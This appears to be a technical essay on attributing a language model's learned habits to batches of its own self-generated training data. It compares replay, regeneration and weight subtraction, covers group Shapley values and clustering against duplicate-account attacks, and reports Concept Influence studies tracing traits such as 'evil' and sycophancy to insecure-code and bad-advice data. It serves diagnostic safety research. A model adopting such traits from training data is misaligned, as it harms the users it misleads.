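Retraining on the rest of the log is replay. RINSE, the data filter that Liu and colleagues built on their scores, uses replay over a window of up to five rounds. It returns to the policy from the start of the window, drops the most harmful records and retrains on the others. On average, it reached the same performance as standard training with 42.8% less new experience. In tests on the two robots, windows longer than about five rounds brought no further benefit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a growing mismatch between the logged data and the altered policy. The same could happen to a language model retrained on a long log that an altered version of it would not have written.

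Regeneration means restoring an earlier checkpoint and continuing training without the batch. The filter from Hu and colleagues does this one round at a time, since each filtered update produces the policy that collects the next round's data. Regeneration also removes any copies of the habit that later batches would have inherited from the removed batch. But a single rerun might turn out better or worse than average, and regeneration won't help much if a reward or a prompt keeps introducing the habit.

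Unlike replay and regeneration, subtracting a logged weight change leaves the later weight changes as they were, although the optimiser calculated them for a model that had already trained on the suspect batch. Batch 1 moved θ from 0 to 0.5, so subtracting its change takes the final model from 0.8 to 0.3. No subset of the four batches could produce that value through training. In a large network, subtraction could likewise produce a model unlike any that training would have reached. The score that credits batches in the order they were applied predicts the result of subtraction exactly, but not the results of replay or regeneration.

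All three repairs give the same result when the suspect batch is the last one, because no later text or update depends on it. The earlier the suspect batch, the more the choice of repair matters. A developer who removes a copied habit by restoring a checkpoint only has to find the batch where the habit started, while one who retrains on the log must delete that batch and every later batch that inherited the habit.

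## Blaming groups and lineages of batches

A developer who deletes a batch along with every later batch that inherited its habit is blaming a set. This avoids the problem that overlapping batches seem to do almost nothing when removed one at a time. The developer still has to choose the set, and there are three natural candidates:

- A *minimal removal set* ends the behaviour when the developer removes it and keeps the rest, and no smaller part of it would do so.
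- A *minimal sufficient set* produces the behaviour on its own, and no smaller part of it would do so.
- A *cluster* is a set of batches that belong together, because their content is similar or because they share an ancestor, an earlier batch that shaped them all.

### Too many minimal sets

Suppose again that the habit counts as present when θ reaches 0.65, so any two of the four carriers are enough. Each of the six pairs is then a minimal sufficient set, and the minimal removal sets are the four groups of three batches from the but-for test. Every carrier belongs to three of the pairs and three of the triples, so minimality gives no reason to prefer one set to another. With ten carriers, any five of which are enough, there are 252 minimal sufficient sets and 210 minimal removal sets.

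The sufficient sets determine the removal sets, and vice versa. A removal set must include at least one batch from every sufficient set, or the remaining batches would still produce the habit. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves a duality of this kind for the input features behind a single prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which features 2 and 3 are sufficient only together, so changing either one can change the prediction. Similarly, the German habit's only minimal sufficient set contained both kinds of number list, and removing either kind ended the habit.

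For batches, the duality holds only if a "sufficient" set must produce the habit whichever other batches are present. Adding one clean batch to the four carriers makes θ 4/6, or 0.667, just above the threshold. Removing any one carrier lowers it to 0.6, so each carrier is now a removal set by itself. Any two carriers would still produce the habit if the model trained on nothing else, but under this definition the only minimal sufficient set is all four. Removing one carrier is also a fragile repair, because if the developer later drops the clean batch, θ rises to 0.75 and the habit returns.

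If adding a batch never weakens the habit, a developer can find one minimal sufficient set without testing every subset. The developer deletes the batches one at a time and restores any batch whose deletion ends the habit. Working from batch 1 to batch 4 leaves batches 3 and 4, while working backwards leaves batches 1 and 2. Both are minimal sufficient sets, and the order of deletion determines which one the developer finds.

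Finding the smallest removal set is harder. Hu and colleagues note that a variant of the problem is NP-hard even in linear regression, so no known fast method works in every case. Researchers usually delete the highest-scoring examples and check whether the behaviour changes. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) did this for 100 test examples, with six deletion sizes and three random seeds, which took 1,800 training runs. Such a search can find a set whose removal changes the behaviour, but it does not prove that the set is the smallest. Removal sets may also be large. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found no small subset of examples that was critical for a network to learn a concept.

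Even so, the full list of minimal sufficient sets is definite. If adding batches never weakens the habit, a batch in every set on the list is necessary for the habit, and a batch in none of them does not affect whether the habit occurs.

### Treating a cluster as one batch

If the developer merges the four identical batches into one cluster, the cluster's solo effect, removal effect and Shapley value are all 0.8. The scores now match because the cluster contains all the overlap and has nothing outside it to interact with.

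Most logs would contain several clusters that still interact, so splitting one cluster can change another's Shapley value, just as splitting a batch can. Suppose team A supplied one of the four batches and team B supplied the other three. Their values are 0.275 and 0.525, but if B registers as three separate teams, A's value falls to 0.2 and the combined value of B's teams rises to 0.6.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. To group versions of Shapley's four axioms they add a fifth, which requires that a group's score not depend on how the rest of the data is divided. They prove that the only rule satisfying all five is to add up the Shapley values of the group's members. If the members are batches, A gets 0.2 and B gets 0.6 however B is subdivided. But the rule assumes a fixed list of members. It does not determine whether they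 should be batches, examples or sentences, and it does not protect against someone who adds copies.

#### Quotient semivalues

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, deal with copies by clustering the data before scoring it. Their method has four steps:

1. A rule marks pairs of items that count as the same thing, using evidence such as matching hashes, similar embeddings or a shared source.
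2. Items connected by these links form a cluster, even if the connection runs through other items.
3. The method trims each cluster to a representative, for example by keeping one copy of each duplicate.
4. It calculates Shapley, Banzhaf or Beta values for the clusters and divides each cluster's value among its contributors.

In the main experiment, eight providers each supplied 60 examples for training a small classifier. When one provider duplicated examples and spread them over extra accounts, its total Shapley value rose to 1.74 times what it would have been had the provider acted honestly. Clustering by near-identical content reduced the ratio to 0.96.

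When the provider split its data among three accounts without copying anything, clustering by content did not help. The provider's total rose to 1.60 times the honest amount with ordinary Shapley values and 1.61 times with content-based clusters. Only knowing who owned the accounts brought it back to 1.00. A developer investigating a self-training log has an advantage over the operator of a data market, because the log can record which examples came from the same generation run.

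Trimming the clusters makes sense for payments but can distort blame. If the developer keeps only one of the four identical batches, the cluster's value is 0.5. The actual model trained on all four and reached 0.8, so the trimmed score leaves out the 0.3 that came from repetition. To explain what happened to a particular model, the developer should put the copies in one cluster but keep them all in the training data.

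#### When the clusters are wrong

Burnat and Davidson tested two kinds of clustering error by introducing them at random. Removing 40% of the correct links raised the cheating provider's gain only from 0.96 to 1.13. Adding false links between different providers' data at a rate of 40% raised it to 2.46, well above the 1.71 in that test without clustering. This was partly because every account in a cluster received an equal share, so a provider with several accounts took more of a cluster it should not have shared. Dividing by the number of distinct examples more than halved the effect of the false links.

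A similarity threshold can be too low or too high. For film reviews, a cosine similarity threshold between 0.78 and 0.90 kept the gain at about 1.01. At 0.50, so many reviews were linked that the clusters merged, and the gain was 2.02. At 0.95, the altered copies no longer counted as similar, and the gain was 1.92. The range that works also varies with the data. Thresholds of 0.95 and above worked for photographs but failed for news articles.

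This is a serious problem for self-generated text, because answers to the same prompt often have similar embeddings even when they express different ideas. Chains of similar answers could easily join most of a log into one cluster, and blaming that cluster would amount to blaming self-training as a whole.

### Scoring groups more cheaply

Once a developer has chosen the groups, scoring them can take much less work than scoring individual examples. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Group Data Attribution* that leaving out each of k groups requires training k + 1 models, while leaving out each of n examples requires n + 1. They also adapted influence functions and similar methods to groups. Calculating the gradient of a group's total loss takes about as long as calculating it for one example, which made these methods up to 10 to 50 times faster on small image, text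 and credit-data models. The adapted methods still calculate a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so they have the same problems with overlap as before.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, instead trained a model to predict group effects. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter language model on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples and recorded its loss on held-out text. Their system, AirRep, learned to rank the subsets by how much each lowered the loss on a given text. On new datasets, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.262 with the results of actual training, compared with 0.185 for the best gradient-based method.

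Most of that accuracy came from learning better embeddings. The embedding model that AirRep started from had a correlation of 0.077. Training that model while averaging over the group raised the correlation to 0.198, and learning to give more weight to the most relevant examples raised it to 0.262.

The weighting formula limits which interactions AirRep can represent. Let sᵢ be the score of example i for the text in question. The group's score is

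Σ αᵢsᵢ, where αᵢ is proportional to exp(|sᵢ|) and the weights add up to 1.

Four identical examples therefore get the same score as one, while the sum of their influences would be four times as large. In the four-batch example, the true value is in between, at 0.8 for four batches and 0.5 for one. A weighted average also cannot exceed its highest member, so AirRep could not represent the German habit, where neither set of number lists had any effect alone. Its training subsets were also all the same size, so it is untested on questions such as whether deleting three batches is better than deleting two.

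### Grouping data by a model's internal features

Similar wording is a poor reason to group examples if the target is a general trait. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used an influence function to estimate how each training example affected the strength of a trait, such as "evil", rather than the loss on a particular answer. They represented the trait as a direction in the model's activations and measured its strength by the activity in that direction.

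They tested the method on four datasets: biased political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each one, ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked and retrained. A language model then judged how evil the new model's answers were. Removing the top examples made the answers substantially less evil on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on each. Tests with Llama-3.1-8B and with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, gave broadly similar results.

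Kowal and colleagues also trained models on only the highest-ranked examples. For insecure code, models trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1%, and those trained on a selected subset had a score of about 10%. So a small part of the data was sufficient to produce the trait, and adding the rest weakened it, as the clean batch did in the threshold example.

The groups came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a language model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject. An example joined a feature's group if it activated that feature strongly enough. For one violent answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions gave high ranks to features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence gave high ranks to features for slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Most of the influence of this second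 set of features came from the misaligned half of the data.

Kowal and colleagues tested removing these groups only on Qwen and the opinions dataset. They deleted all the data for one feature after another until they had removed a chosen share of the examples, then retrained. Removing groups chosen with Concept Influence again changed the trait more than removing groups chosen with ordinary influence functions, especially when 25% to 80% of the data was removed. However, the groups were so broad that the top 20% of features covered about 70% of the examples, so deleting them would also discard a lot of other material. Kowal and colleagues don't claim that these features are the best way to group data.

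They also tried a much faster method, which scores each example by how strongly it activates the trait's direction before any fine-tuning. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds instead of 1,170. The faster method worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on the maths errors. A developer could use it for a first pass through a large log, but a low score would not show that a batch was harmless.

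### A group effect is a distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution, because results vary between seeds. It defines the influence of some data as the change in that distribution when the data are left out. Both the average and the spread can change.

Suppose a habit appears in 50% of answers in every run that includes a certain group. Without the group, it appears in no answers in half the runs and in every answer in the other half. The average effect of removing the group is zero, but the group still matters to anyone who has to release one model. The *Wasserstein distance* detects this difference because it measures how far results must move to turn one distribution into the other. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use a version that takes the root mean square of the moves, which is 50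 percentage points here.

They found a similar disagreement in a small regression problem. One data point had the largest effect on the average prediction, and another had the largest effect on the distribution of predictions, because removing it made them vary much more between runs.

Noise also changes which sets count as minimal. Suppose θ varies between runs, normally distributed around its values in the four-batch example with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two carriers then reach 0.65 in about 63% of runs, and three reach it in about 98%. If "sufficient" means that the habit appears in at least 90% of runs, the minimal sufficient sets are the four triples instead of the six pairs. If "ended" means that the habit is absent in at least 90% of runs, the minimal removal sets are the same four triples. After two carriers are deleted, the model may or may not have the habit, so neither list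 determines the other any more.

Ley and colleagues argue that the influence of one example among billions may be ill-defined, since removing it is unlikely to produce a statistically significant change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues disagree, describing leave-one-out as noisy rather than broken. They seem to be right about the definition, because two distributions can differ slightly even if nobody can do enough training runs to measure the difference. But groups are still more practical for a developer who has to act on the result, because their larger effect takes fewer runs to detect.

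Another option is to hold the randomness fixed, so that each deletion has a single outcome. *MAGIC* (2025) does this to predict how one specific model would have turned out with different data. For Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of repeating the fine-tuning without random 1% subsets of the data. This is the right method for investigating a model that has already caused harm. It is less useful for deciding what to leave out of the next run, because rankings of individual data blocks in *MathaMAGICal* barely agreed between seeds.

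### A test for four logged batches

With only four batches, a developer can measure v for every subset. The four most recent batches are the easiest to test, because no later training complicates the comparison. The developer chooses the target behaviour and a fixed set of test prompts, restores the checkpoint from before the first of the four, and runs two versions of the experiment:

- **Replay:** For each of the 16 subsets, train on the logged batches in that subset in their original order and skip the others.
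- **Regeneration:** Use the same 16 patterns of trained and skipped updates, but have the current model write the second, third and fourth batches anew from the logged prompts. The first batch keeps its logged text, because nothing in the experiment could have changed it.

Running each pattern with eight seeds gives 128 results per version. If each update continues from the previous checkpoint, patterns that start the same way can share their early updates. Each seed then needs 15 updates instead of 32, for a total of 240 across all seeds and both versions. By comparison, Zweiger and colleagues ran 750 small fine-tuning jobs in each round of SEAL.

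The experiment also needs a control for the amount of data. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a study of image generators, compared deleting highly ranked examples with deleting the same number at random. The developer could similarly delete a random quarter of the examples across the four batches. If this changes the behaviour as much as skipping a particular batch of the same size, that batch does not stand out from the rest of the data.

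#### Detecting redundancy and synergy

The results for all 16 subsets can distinguish several ways batches might combine. In the table below, the pair contrast is the second difference of two batches, averaged over the four combinations of the other two.

| How the batches combine | Sum of solo effects | Sum of removal effects | Joint effect | Pair contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 for every pair |
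| Four identical batches | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.133 for every pair |
| The habit needs all four | 0 | 4 | 1 | +0.25 for every pair |
| The habit needs 1 or 2, and also 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.75 for 1 and 2, and for 3 and 4; +0.25 for the other pairs |

Comparing replay with regeneration then shows whether later batches copied the habit. If all four logged batches are identical, v averages 0.53 under replay over the eight patterns that skip batch 1. Under regeneration, the average falls to 0 if the later batches copied the habit from batch 1, but stays at 0.53 if a reward put the habit into each batch separately.

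Whether eight seeds are enough depends on the noise. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a pair contrast is about σ/√s, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and s is the number of seeds. With σ = 0.05 and eight seeds, the standard error is 0.018, and a contrast of −0.133 is easy to detect. With σ = 0.30, as in Nautiyal's runs, the standard error is 0.106, too large to distinguish that contrast from zero. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 36 seeds. The developer should therefore first estimate σ by training on the full set with several seeds. Because some runs share early updates, it is also safer to calculate each contrast separately for each seed and measure how much it varies across seeds.

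For a longer log, each of the four units could be a group of batches. The same design would then measure how the groups interact, but not whether the developer had grouped the batches sensibly.

#### What the log must record

The replay version needs little more than the batches and a checkpoint. Regeneration needs enough information to run the original loop again:

| Log entry | Why the experiment needs it |
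|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint, including the optimiser's state | To identify the model that wrote each batch and to restart training from the right point |
| Prompts, including any earlier outputs they quote | To give the altered model the same tasks and to trace text that passed directly from one batch to another |
| Sampling seeds and settings | To reproduce the original outputs and to find random draws that several prompts shared |
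| Filter decisions, including scores and rejected outputs | To apply the same filter again and to check whether it favoured the habit |
| Order of batches and of examples within them | To repeat the updates in the right sequence |

Rejected outputs show whether a batch is full of "goblins" because the model wrote little else or because the filter rejected everything else. Developers may be tempted to discard them to save space, but regenerating the batch with the same filter would not distinguish between these explanations.

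### Similarity and ancestry

Blaming groups may seem to replace one arbitrary choice with another, since the verdict then depends on which batches belong together instead of where one batch ends and the next begins. A developer could group answers by subject, format or tone, and each grouping could blame different batches. A developer who chose the similarity threshold after seeing the results could easily protect a favoured batch.

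The best reply is that a log can record ancestry as a fact, without the judgement that similarity always requires. Burnat and Davidson prove that a system that sees only the data and the account names cannot tell one provider with two identical accounts from two providers who happened to produce the same data. The identical batches in the replay example raise the same problem, since they would look the same whether batch 1 spread the habit or a reward introduced it four times.

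Grouping batches by ancestry can also make the two counterfactuals agree. In the example with the copied habit, they gave very different effects for batch 1 alone. If the developer instead removes the whole lineage of four batches, both give an effect of 0.8.

Recorded ancestry is often too broad to be useful. In a single chain of updates, every batch descends from every earlier one, so the lineage of the first batch is the entire log. A narrower record, such as which prompts quoted which outputs, misses habits that passed through the weights. The developer can use the log to find which batches could have inherited a habit, but has to regenerate them to find out which ones did.

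The shared origin may also lie outside the batches. If the same reward favoured the habit in every round, that reward makes the batches a natural group, even if none of them influenced the others.

The developer still has to use judgement after regenerating a batch. Suppose the batch shows the habit in 60% of its answers as logged, and in 25% when a model trained without the suspect batch rewrites it. The developer must choose a cut-off to decide whether that batch belongs to the lineage, but can set it before running the experiment, and other people can check the percentages.
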